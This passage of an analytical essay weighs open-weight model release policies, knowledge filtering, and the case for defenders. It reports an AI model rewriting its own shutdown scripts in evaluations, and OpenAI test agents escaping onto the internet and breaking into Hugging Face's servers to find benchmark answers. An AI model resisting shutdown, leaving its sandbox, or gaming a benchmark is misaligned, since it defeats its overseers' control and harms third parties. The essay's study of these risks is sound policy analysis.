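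This comparison is useful because few developers publish what their model would have scored without the safeguard. The reduction is modest. Although the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%, the model still succeeded about nine-tenths as often as the unrestricted version. If the scores are shares of tasks solved and failures were pure chance, an attacker could make up the difference by trying each task twice, which would succeed 96% of the time. Failures are rarely pure chance, so the true figure would be lower. The Indian Express notes that nobody had independently verified the results.

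K3.1 Pro also outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3, on the same test, so it could be more useful to an attacker than K3 even with its hacking ability reduced. In the joint AISI and CAISI evaluation, published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

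Moonshot said that it aims not to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, an open model could improve a great deal without extending it.

The removal may also have been incomplete. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more training after pretraining, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, likewise infers that the two share a base. If so, whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining is probably still in the weights, and the filtering mainly kept later training from adding more. O'Brien and colleagues removed the material before pretraining, so their results on tamper resistance do not carry over to K3.1 Pro.

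Tencent instead tried to separate defense from attack within the training data for Hy4, which it released on 4 November. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company kept material on finding and fixing software flaws but excluded material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Reuters' article of the same title adds reverse engineering, the study of how a finished program works, to the excluded subjects. Defenders also use reverse engineering to analyze malicious software, so excluding it probably made the model less useful to them.

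Tencent's security specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software. The company also said the model could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. Sunil and Baptista give no scores, no comparison with an unfiltered version, and no baseline for "higher". Tencent promised to publish the weights later, with a report on its safety tests.

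Alibaba disclosed the least about its methods. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* lists Alibaba's recent models among those with reduced offensive and improved defensive abilities, but it gives no scores and doesn't describe what Alibaba removed. Alibaba also kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private, which protects against fine-tuning whether or not the removal worked.

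None of these accounts mentions a test of whether fine-tuning restores the lost ability, which is the test that matters most for an open release. Moonshot is unusually well placed to run it, because it has the removed data and an unrestricted version to compare with. It could fine-tune K3.1 Pro on hacking material and report

*share restored = (score after fine-tuning − 81.0) ÷ (90.5 − 81.0)*

for several amounts of training. If a week of training on public exercises brought the score to 88%, an attacker would have regained 74% of what Moonshot removed. If months of work brought it to only 83%, the removal would be a real obstacle. Li Xiaojian of Fangcun AI told Ding and Anderson that stripping out offensive material is a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but "not perfect". Without a figure of this kind, it is hard to judge how imperfect it is.

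### What a release argument could claim

A developer that wanted to rely on removed knowledge would need an argument with roughly these steps:

1. With its refusals gone, the model still lacks the knowledge to give serious help in the dangerous field.
2. Putting the knowledge back takes at least a certain amount of data, computing power and expertise.
3. Attackers who have those resources would gain little from this model, because they have other ways to get the same help.
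4. Attackers who lack them cannot get a restored copy from somebody else.
5. Therefore the release adds little danger.

A developer can support the first step with ordinary tests if it also tests the model with a browser and relevant documents. The best published evidence for the claim about cost comes from models about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3. Larger models may learn a subject from fewer examples or infer missing facts from related ones. O'Brien and colleagues call for research on how filtering works at different model sizes. Even if a long attack fails, a different kind of attack could succeed at a lower cost.

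The claim that no restored copy will circulate is the weakest, because once one group has retrained the model and published the result, anyone else can use that copy without paying to retrain the model themselves.

The remaining argument is that removing dangerous knowledge delays misuse. For biology, a developer that filtered thoroughly before training could reasonably say that it had made the model much harder to misuse for people without expert data of their own. For cybersecurity, Moonshot could say that its model is somewhat worse at attacks than it would otherwise have been, but not that it is incapable of them, since it scored 81%.

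Other models could end the delay that filtering provides. Stronger models may make the missing training data easier to write, or another developer may release an equally strong model trained on unfiltered data. Filtering alone therefore achieves little if the developer's model is weaker than other open models, and can achieve the most if it is the strongest open model, for as long as that lead lasts.

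That developer also has to decide whether to filter the data before pretraining begins. A company that discovers dangerous knowledge in its final tests would have to pay to train the model again on filtered data. Otherwise, it can try to suppress the knowledge, using the methods that have held up worst, or keep the weights private.

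## Written rules for open release in 2026

Even after comparing its model with others, fine-tuning it as an attacker would and filtering its training data, a developer needs a rule for deciding whether the results are good enough to publish the weights. OpenAI used two questions for gpt-oss in 2025, and three fuller rules followed in 2026. In July, Thinking Machines explained how it had decided to release its Inkling models. In the autumn, Z.ai and Concordia AI published a framework for any developer of leading open-weight models. In December, DeepSeek published a policy for its own releases.

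All three rules allow for steps between withholding a model and publishing its weights, such as monitored access through the developer's servers. Thinking Machines wants developers to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. The rules differ mainly in what evidence would justify publishing the weights, which nobody can reverse.

### Inkling and "material incremental risk"

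Inkling and its smaller version, Inkling-Small, were not among the most capable models when they came out. Thinking Machines therefore asked mainly whether releasing their weights would add "material incremental risk" beyond that of existing open-weight models. This is a marginal-risk test with open models as the baseline. The word "material" allows a release that adds a little risk, and how much is too much is a matter of judgment.

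The company calls a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability "important but not sufficient", because a model with ordinary scores might still make existing dangerous help easier to use. It therefore also considered how easily people could get, run and customize Inkling, and what its ability to handle images and sound would add. OpenAI had counted the text-only limitation in gpt-oss's favor, but Inkling does not have that limitation, so it could be more useful in a laboratory than a text-only model with the same score on written questions.

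Thinking Machines collected three kinds of evidence. Its own tests on weapons and hacking checked both what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. It also tested ordinary misuse, including misuse by agents with tools, and harmful prompts in 17 languages paired with harmless ones that looked similar. In all these tests, the Inkling models performed about the same as other open-weight models.

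Four outside organizations tested Inkling before release:

- Scale AI looked for answers that broke the company's own specification of how the model should behave.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
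- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when someone was testing it.

FAR.AI's work is the most relevant to whether an attacker would gain from having the weights. The tests by Scale AI and Handshake AI matter more for people who use the model as released, and Apollo Research examined what the model might do against its user's wishes.

The third kind of evidence was a study that fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case capabilities. Few developers besides OpenAI had attempted one. Inkling's developer concluded from all the results that releasing it was "not likely to add material risk" beyond existing open-weight models. That conclusion could be correct even if the existing models were already dangerous. A developer needs a limit that does not depend on other models to rule that out.

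### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's policy combines a comparison with such a limit. The company published a 12-page summary on 3 December 2026, and the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi carried a detailed account by 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek assigns each model a separate level for each of four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

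| Level | The model's capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest model in a reference set of open-weight models | Pass the applicable safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below a reference set of frontier models | Red-line analysis, strict mitigations, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, committee approval |
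| L3 | At or above the frontier reference level | Red-line analysis that finds an internally documented safety margin, committee approval |

If *c* is the model's capability in one area, *o* that of the strongest open reference model and *f* the frontier reference level, the model is L1 in that area when *c < o*, L2 when *o ≤ c < f*, and L3 when *c ≥ f*. The strictest conditions apply if a model reaches L3 in even one area, according to Inc. Russia. A model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at hacking could therefore fail to qualify for open release.

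A red line is an outcome or level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept, whatever other models can do. At L3, the company must find that the risk remaining after mitigation is below the red line by some margin, and record that finding internally. If it judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that the company could then pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability.

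DeepSeek assesses its website and programming interface separately from the weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that approval to offer a model online does not authorize publication of its files. Separate assessment closes a gap in DeepSeek's safety report on R1, where the best results depended on a risk control system that did not come with the downloaded model.

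DeepSeek now tests candidates for open release without those outside protections. 程 lists this as one of the conditions for L2. TechNode and 刘 (2026), in the financial newspaper Yicai's article *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describe it as a requirement for every open-weight candidate. None of the three mentions a test after hostile fine-tuning.

Testing a model without filters still leaves its trained refusals in place. If DeepSeek runs only these tests, it will learn what an ordinary user can get from the model but will underestimate what a determined attacker can.

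At L2, DeepSeek prioritises mitigations that keep working after release. 程 describes three groups of protections. The company cleans and filters its pretraining data and trains the model to behave safely; it puts guardrails around its own service; and it releases open weights with a model card and licence terms that prohibit harmful uses. Of these, data filtering is probably the most useful at L2, provided DeepSeek filters out the right material.

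For each harm, DeepSeek also records the severity and likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions. Recording the cumulative contribution partly addresses the objection that small increases add up over many releases. To address it fully, DeepSeek would also have to set a limit on that contribution.

### Red and yellow lines

In the Z.ai and Concordia AI framework, Tse and colleagues start from limits and compare a model with others mainly to decide how much testing its release needs. They distinguish red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, from yellow lines, which are early warnings that a developer should strengthen its safety measures. They take both from a general framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab and adapt them to open weights.

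The main change is that an open-weight model crosses a line at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Tse and colleagues derive this from four considerations:

- the deployment environment, which the developer cannot control or observe after release;
- the threat source, which includes everyone who can download the model or a modified copy;
- the enabling capability, measured as the most a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights;
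- societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The framework has no formula for this and relies on an overall judgment. It also lets developers raise the triggers over time if the open-source community becomes good at finding and fixing threats.

A developer counts the same danger twice if it lowers the threshold because attackers can fine-tune the model, and then tests a fine-tuned copy against the lower threshold. The test already accounts for what fine-tuning adds. But there is good reason to keep some of the reduction, because the test does not account for the loss of monitoring and account bans.

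The results place a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the model's refusals, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving access to vetted researchers first. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a model moves into the red zone after publication, the developer cannot withdraw it and has to rely on others to act, such as the platforms that host copies.

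Tse and colleagues account for marginal risk by making the intensity of evaluation depend on how a model compares with the best closed models. Their scale has steps for models that exceed the best closed models, match them or fall well below them, but it does not clearly cover a model slightly below them, where a strong open release is most likely to be. Tse and colleagues also ask developers to weigh the added risk against the added benefit, and accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model.

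Z.ai and its co-authors give GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and opened the API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. This is a considerable change from GLM-5.2, for which CAISI found no Z.ai results on cyber capability or safeguards. However, the description comes from Z.ai and its co-authors, and it does not show what result would have kept the weights private.

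The framework seems to have influenced DeepSeek. According to 程, DeepSeek's policy lists nearly the same benefits of open weights as the framework's summary, including that customizable defenses reduce dependence on a single point of failure. Both documents also state that the question is usually which channel to use for a release, rather than whether to release at all.

DeepSeek treats loss of control as one of its four risk areas for open weights. Tse and colleagues keep the general framework's red lines for loss of control but leave it out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases it.

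### The same model under four rules

Suppose a model, X, scores 62 on a test of cyberattack skills, while the best open-weight model scores 60 and the best closed model scores 80. In the other risk areas, X scores well below the best open-weight model. After hostile fine-tuning, X scores 69 on the cyberattack test.

Suppose OpenAI's High threshold and the Z.ai and Concordia framework's yellow line for a closed model are both at 72. A developer following the framework lowers the line to 67 for open weights because it will not be able to monitor users. These numbers are invented, and the framework does not specify how much to lower the line.

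OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to High capability and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do. It asked the second question only about biology, so applying it to X means extending it to cybersecurity.

| Case | Inkling's test | DeepSeek's policy | Z.ai and Concordia framework | OpenAI's two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X as described | Publish if a 2-point lead is not "material" | L2: publish only after red-line analysis, mitigations and committee approval | Yellow zone: restricted or staged release | Publish |
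| A rival publishes a model that scores 65 before X comes out | Publish | L1: publish after the applicable evaluation | Yellow zone | Publish |
| Fine-tuning raises X to 74 instead of 69 | Depends on how far fine-tuning would raise existing open models | L2, if DeepSeek's tests leave out fine-tuning | Yellow zone, or red if X crosses a red line | Withhold |
| X runs on one graphics card and the model that scores 60 does not | May withhold, because X makes the ability easier to use | L2 | Yellow zone, perhaps with a lower trigger | Publish |

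X as described gets different verdicts because the rules require extra checks at different points. Under Inkling's test, a small lead over other open models may not matter. Under DeepSeek's policy, matching the strongest open model already requires more analysis and approval. Under OpenAI's questions, X can be released because it stays below 72 after fine-tuning, while the framework calls for a slower release because 69 is above the lowered line.

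The rival's release changes DeepSeek's verdict even though X has not changed. This is reasonable as a judgment about marginal risk, since attackers can now download a better model. But DeepSeek would also no longer have to do the red-line analysis, which might have shown that both models were too dangerous. The rival's release would not change the verdict under the framework or OpenAI's first question.

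When fine-tuning raises X to 74, OpenAI's questions lead to the strictest verdict, because hardly any of the safeguards required at High would still work once the weights were published. DeepSeek's verdict stays the same unless the company runs tests beyond those described in press accounts. A committee could still consider fine-tuning in a red-line analysis, but only if someone had measured its effect.

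The smaller model shows why Thinking Machines considers accessibility, since far more people could run it even though its score is no higher. Under OpenAI's questions, the easier access would matter only if OpenAI counted it as a significant advance.

These verdicts are not predictions of what the companies would do, and they depend on where the lines are set. If the framework's line were at 70 instead of 67, X as described would be in the green zone, and the framework and OpenAI's questions would lead to the same verdict.

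DeepSeek's L3 threshold also moves with the leading closed models. If those models improved from 80 to 90, a model that scored 85 would drop from L3 to L2 without becoming any safer. It would still need a red-line analysis, but the explicit requirement to document a margin would no longer apply. Because open models usually trail closed ones by some months, most of DeepSeek's releases will probably fall below L3, so the company may rarely have to apply its best-known rule.

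### Who checks the margin

DeepSeek has set up an AI ethics committee to oversee the policy. 刘 reports that it has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies, who come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek needs the committee's approval to publish weights at L2 and above, and the committee can invite outside experts. The people who approve a release therefore work for the company that wants to make it, and some of them help build or sell the product.

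OpenAI's arrangement for gpt-oss was similar. The Z.ai and Concordia framework recommends an outside audit, among other measures, for models that exceed the closed frontier, which X does not.

The word "margin" also needs a definition. Let *L* be the red line on some scale of risk, *R* the estimate of the remaining risk and *u* the amount by which the true risk might plausibly exceed that estimate. A cautious developer would accept only a margin that survives the uncertainty:

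*L − (R + u) > 0*

Suppose the red line is a risk of 10 and the developer estimates the model's risk at 6. If the true risk could be 2 points higher than the estimate, a margin of 2 remains. If it could be 5 points higher, it might be 11, and the developer has not shown that it is below the line. Since risk estimates are more uncertain for open weights than for a hosted service, DeepSeek might be able to show that a model is below the line when offered on its website, but not when the weights can be downloaded.

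DeepSeek records uncertainty, so it could do this calculation. But its red lines rest mainly on expert judgment about frontier safety and on an emerging international discussion, according to the policy text quoted in the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Red lines based on judgment are hard to express as numbers. 程 lists how to quantify the safety margin as one of the real tests the policy still faces.

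An internal record could still help if a release went badly, because a regulator might be able to ask for it and see who had approved the margin and on what grounds. Before the release, outsiders will have to rely on what DeepSeek chooses to publish. The company promises a model card with every general-purpose model. 程 reports that the card will confirm that DeepSeek has completed the evaluation, summarize the results, including any from outside testers, and give the reasons for the release decision. For an L3 model, those reasons would be incomplete without the size of the margin and its uncertainty.

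DeepSeek has also paid Concordia AI for an outside evaluation, which Concordia published in November 2026 as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The terms were good for a commissioned study. The two companies agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the findings, and DeepSeek had no right to review, change or veto those findings.

However, Concordia AI has ties to some of the developers whose models it tests. Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI* reports that it has formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei. It also wrote its framework with Z.ai, whose GLM 5.3 was among the models it compared with DeepSeek's. Nothing suggests that these ties changed the results, but Concordia AI now helps to write the rules, works with companies that follow them and tests the models.

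Concordia AI's method was also weaker than its own framework recommends. It tested V4 Pro 0813 through a programming interface, with and without additional guardrails. Tse and colleagues write that audits of open-weight systems need full access to the weights and internal states. An evaluator working only through an interface cannot make arbitrary changes to the weights. The study is therefore useful evidence about the model as released and about jailbreaks, but it does not show what the model could do after fine-tuning.

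Other developers have also started to use outside testers. Báo Mới reports that Tencent had the safety start-up Alice and Beijing's Fangcun AI assess the risks of Hy4 before releasing it as an open-weight model.

### When nobody has assessed the reference model

DeepSeek's L1 and Inkling's test both compare a new model with existing open models, which is a weakness because those models may never have been shown to be safe.

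Concordia AI compared DeepSeek's flagship, V4 Pro 0813, with GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. It found that V4 Pro 0813's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best open-weight and the best closed models in all five areas it tested. If DeepSeek used the same models as references, V4 Pro 0813 would be L1 in all five.

The same study found that the model:

- helps users find and exploit software vulnerabilities, though it cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself;
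- exceeds human baselines on some biology tests and may help with laboratory troubleshooting;
- lost roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 on safety when testers adapted their jailbreaks to it;
- rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12% with them.

The shutdown result should be treated with caution because Concordia AI often saw signs that the model recognized that kind of test. It also measures what the model tends to do, while DeepSeek's levels rank models by what they can do. The biology and hacking findings do measure ability, and few people would call a model with those results harmless. The model would belong at L1 because stronger open models exist, but the level alone would not show whether those models were safe to publish.

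For Kimi K3, the tests by AISI and CAISI supply some of the missing evidence, but only for cyberattacks, one of DeepSeek's four areas. A developer could fill the gap by downloading the reference model's weights and running its own tests, including hostile fine-tuning. That would cost more than running the usual benchmarks on both models, but the developer would then know the baseline.

DeepSeek's promise not to release a model with unacceptable remaining risk applies at every level, so L1 is not an automatic permission. But the press accounts describe a red-line analysis only at L2 and L3, and a team that does a lighter evaluation of an L1 model is less likely to discover that the risk is unacceptable.

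Meta's revised framework avoids part of this problem because its test is whether people could bring about a catastrophe without any general-purpose AI. Z.ai and Concordia's red lines also stay fixed when another company publishes a model. A developer could use DeepSeek's levels to decide how much extra work a release needs, and still require a short red-line analysis, even at L1, whenever nobody has assessed the strongest reference model.

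### Whether DeepSeek will keep its promise

Early reactions to DeepSeek's policy were mostly about enforcement. 刘 writes that it is unclear whether companies in such a competitive industry will strictly follow their self-imposed safety promises, especially when these conflict with commercial interests. 程 asks whether DeepSeek will keep up its tests without guardrails, and whether it can contain warning signs after a release.

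The last doubt is the hardest to answer for open weights. DeepSeek plans to follow public reports and research about its released models and to accept reports of problems through a published contact. DeepSeek could learn from these that a model was more dangerous than it had thought, but it could not recall copies already downloaded.

Commercial pressure could also favor withholding weights. DeepSeek can keep an L3 model private and still sell access to it, so obeying the rule need not mean losing the revenue from its best model. Inc. Russia points out that business customers would then depend more on DeepSeek's cloud service, though they could still switch to open models from Alibaba, Moonshot and others. A company could therefore cite safety for a decision it had made for profit. This would be easier to detect if the company published its red-line analysis of the withheld model, without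 the dangerous details.

DeepSeek's policy addresses the concern about openness by reaffirming the company's commitment to open weights. Exame notes that the company did not announce closing any particular model. Until DeepSeek classes a model as L3, outsiders cannot tell how large a margin it considers sufficient.

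## Benefit to defenders and the value of waiting

A developer can accept that releasing its model would help some attackers and still favor release because it expects defenders to gain more. Tse and colleagues describe this gain in cybersecurity, where defenders can inspect an open-weight model, adapt it and run it on their own machines to look for vulnerabilities or respond to an intrusion, so they depend less on a few closed providers.

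This justifies a release that adds risk only if three premises hold:

1. Defenders need the weights, because supervised access to a hosted model would not be enough.
2. Defenders turn the model's help into protection before attackers turn it into harm.
3. The gain falls in the same domain as the harm, or is large enough to outweigh a harm elsewhere.

The last premise is easy to overlook. A developer that publishes a general model releases its biology and hacking capabilities together, and better-protected web servers do not make anyone safer from a pathogen.

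### The letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and other companies published an open letter in support of open weights. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day. Google and OpenAI joined that weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and by 3 August the letter had more than 270. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks signed, as did chipmakers and cloud companies that earn money when customers run their own models, but Anthropic did not.

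Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is mostly about competition, cost and customers' control over their technology, with two paragraphs on safety. The companies concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength to detect, simulate and respond to attacks, and that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. They also point out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

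These are good reasons to expect defenders to gain something. But the companies don't estimate what attackers would gain from the same release, so a reader cannot tell which side would gain more. Their argument about attackers and defenders also covers only cybersecurity, and the letter does not mention biological weapons.

### Anthropic's response

Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, a few days later. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would not prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

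Amodei agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite was at least as likely. The signatories never wrote that defenders would gain more, but leaving open weights unrestricted is hard to defend on security grounds unless something close to that is true.

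He wants governments to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and to exempt weaker ones. He says whether open models pose more risk should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Tests can show that a model finds vulnerabilities, but the balance between attackers and defenders also depends on how quickly hospitals and water companies will install the patches, which tests can't show.

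Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from rules that made open releases harder. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports an objection from the Trump administration adviser David Sacks and others that such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture and entrench the largest companies. Amodei denies that protection from competition was ever his goal. Many of the letter's signatories have the opposite commercial interest, so motives do little to show which side is right.

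### What Hugging Face needed after the breach

The best evidence that defenders need weights comes from an attack earlier that month, when AI agents broke into the servers of the model library Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that the agents were its own models, which it had been testing with reduced refusals on a hacking benchmark. They had escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers.

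Hugging Face's investigators had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the material to leading closed models, which Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The providers' guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The investigators then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log on the company's systems.

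The case shows that safeguards on hosted models can stop legitimate defensive work in an emergency. It is weaker evidence that open weights are the only solution. By 28 July OpenAI had added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber program, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. If Hugging Face had been in such a program before the attack, it might not have needed GLM-5.2 to avoid the guardrails, but it would still have had to send attacker data and live credentials to an outside provider.

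GLM-5.2 was also already public, and it was good enough even though the attackers included a more capable unreleased model. The episode therefore supports having some capable open model available, but it doesn't show that defenders needed the next, more dangerous one. Hugging Face, which signed the July letter, advised defenders to have a model vetted and ready before an incident, and wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

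Smaller organizations may find that advice hard to follow. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that local hardware usually limits people to small models, which are weaker than the leading closed models. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) predicts that open models will be most useful for parts of the work, such as drafting patches, filtering reports or analyzing private code that a company cannot send outside. It also warns that a cheap model can produce so many false alarms that checking them costs more than the model saves.

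People whom no access program has approved need open weights most. The programmer antirez, replying to Amodei, argues that open-source maintainers outside these programs miss bugs they could otherwise find, while determined attackers get access to frontier models or train open ones for attacks. A provider could admit more maintainers, but it would have to identify and vet thousands of people, many of them volunteers.

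### Finding a flaw and fixing it

Whether defenders act faster is an old question about publishing security research. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, take up a set of factors proposed by Shevlane and Dafoe:

- how likely each side is to get the knowledge without publication;
- how well each side can absorb and apply it;
- how many additional people will work on defenses;
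- whether good fixes exist;
- how hard it is to spread the fixes to everyone who needs them.

These factors usually favor openness in software. Attackers would often find a flaw anyway, a patch tends to remove it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. This record is why many programmers trust openness. But when someone publishes a model that is good at hacking, defenders have to repair everything it can attack, including old systems that nobody maintains, rather than the single program they would repair if its code were published.

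How quickly users install patches can matter more than how quickly defenders find flaws. In the invented example below, a defender finds a flaw after 60 days and an attacker has a working attack after 80. A new open model makes both four times as fast, but users don't install patches any faster.

| Time users take to install the patch | Model available? | Patch installed | Attack ready | Days exposed |
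|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | No | Day 100 | Day 80 | 20 |
| 40 days | Yes | Day 55 | Day 20 | 35 |
| 5 days | No | Day 65 | Day 80 | 0 |
| 5 days | Yes | Day 20 | Day 20 | 0 |

When updates are quick, the model does no harm and the flaw disappears 45 days earlier, but when they are slow, the model lengthens the exposure from 20 days to 35, even though it helps attackers and defenders equally. The same release could therefore do no harm to a browser that updates itself but leave a hospital scanner that needs a technician's visit exposed for longer.

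Seger and colleagues note that developers and users who build on open-source software fail to install patches more often than not. Zhang cites early polling by Potter and colleagues (2025), which suggests that experts increasingly agree that AI may favor attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term. This is opinion rather than measurement, but it fits the example. Attackers can use a new ability at once, while defenders benefit gradually as they fix old flaws.

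The cyber argument is therefore strongest for models that add little to what attackers already have, and for software whose owners can patch it quickly. For a model clearly more capable than existing open ones, a developer would need evidence about how quickly owners install patches, as well as evidence about the model.

### Biology

Biological defenses can't be distributed as automatic updates. Amodei's main example is a model that helps someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon. He writes that defense would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American program that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. Judged by Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, biological fixes are hard to find and slow to spread.

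The first premise is weaker here too. The people who develop vaccines and treatments mostly work in laboratories and companies that a provider can identify, so supervised access should reach a larger share of them than of volunteer programmers. They may still want the weights so that they can keep data confidential or train a model on their own results, but those are reasons to give the weights to them rather than to everyone.

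Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, is less worried. He observes that most bioterrorists are ineffective, and that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He argues that AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would come first and governments would then act. He therefore sees little point in campaigning for restrictions now.

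Alexander himself raises the best objection. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that there may be no small attack before a large one. Open weights add another problem because a government reacting to the first attack could stop later releases but could not recall the model that made the attack possible.

antirez suggests separating the two domains by filtering certain branches of science out of the training data once models become dangerous enough. If this worked for a large model, the developer would have to weigh only the cyber risk against the cyber benefit.

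### Who a delay holds back

A developer can publish a closed model later but cannot take it back once it is published. Seger and colleagues conclude that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish "at least initially" but may become safe to publish as society's defenses improve. Waiting is then valuable, provided that it slows attackers more than it slows defenders.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of that condition. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, may steal a withheld model's weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign equivalent. Defenders with few resources often can't. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. If a group finds a substitute at an average rate of λ per year, the capability that an immediate release adds for it, *t* years later, is

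*q × e^(−λt)*

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group and the other factor is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. Commey's baseline rates are assumptions, not measurements. With equal usefulness for everyone, they give these results after one year:

| Group | Average time to find a substitute | Share of the model's usefulness that release adds |
|---|---|---|
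| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Nearly 100% |

The strongest argument for release is that, under these assumptions, withholding the model hinders defenders more than it hinders the sophisticated attackers it targets. But release helps opportunistic attackers most, so the decision depends on how much damage they can do with a strong model. When Commey varied the assumptions, each of the four policies in the study, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, was best in some cases. A developer can use Commey's model to identify what to measure, but not to choose a policy.

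It also shows what a delay has to achieve. Suppose selected defenders get the model first. They gain a head start only if they put protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year and the wait lasts τ years, Commey's assumptions imply that the chance of this is

*μ ÷ (μ + λ) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]*

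At Commey's rate for attackers (λ = 0.95), a three-month wait succeeds 57% of the time and a six-month wait 74% if defenders need three months on average (μ = 4). If defenders need a year, the three-month wait succeeds only 20% of the time. Helping defenders work faster can therefore raise the chance of success more than a longer wait.

### A three-month wait, with and without a rival

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing a model would bring its users benefits worth $20 million a month. Attackers would use it to cause an extra $50 million in damage a month for three months, until defenders had fixed the weaknesses they were exploiting. If the developer instead waited three months and gave defenders supervised access in the meantime, defenders would fix the same weaknesses before the release. Waiting would cost $60 million in lost benefits and prevent $150 million in damage,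 a net gain of $90 million.

Now suppose a rival publishes an equally capable open-weight model on the first day of the wait. Attackers use that model, so waiting prevents no damage. Most users also switch to it, but the developer's model would still have been worth $5 million a month to people the rival's model does not suit. Waiting now costs $15 million.

If the rival's model arrives after *t* months, where *t* is between 0 and 3, the net gain from waiting in millions of dollars is

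*30t − 5(3 − t) = 35t − 15*

Waiting is better if the rival takes more than about 13 days to publish. The threshold is this short because the damage in this example is much larger than the benefits, and it would be longer for a less dangerous model. The developer can also avoid most of the loss by publishing as soon as the rival does, rather than publishing early on the assumption that the rival will.

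The gain also depends on defenders using the time. If nobody fixed anything during the three months, the wait would have cost $60 million and only delayed the $150 million of damage.

### Widening access in stages

Staged release is an attempt to make the waiting time useful. Thinking Machines describes steps that a developer could take before it decides about the weights:

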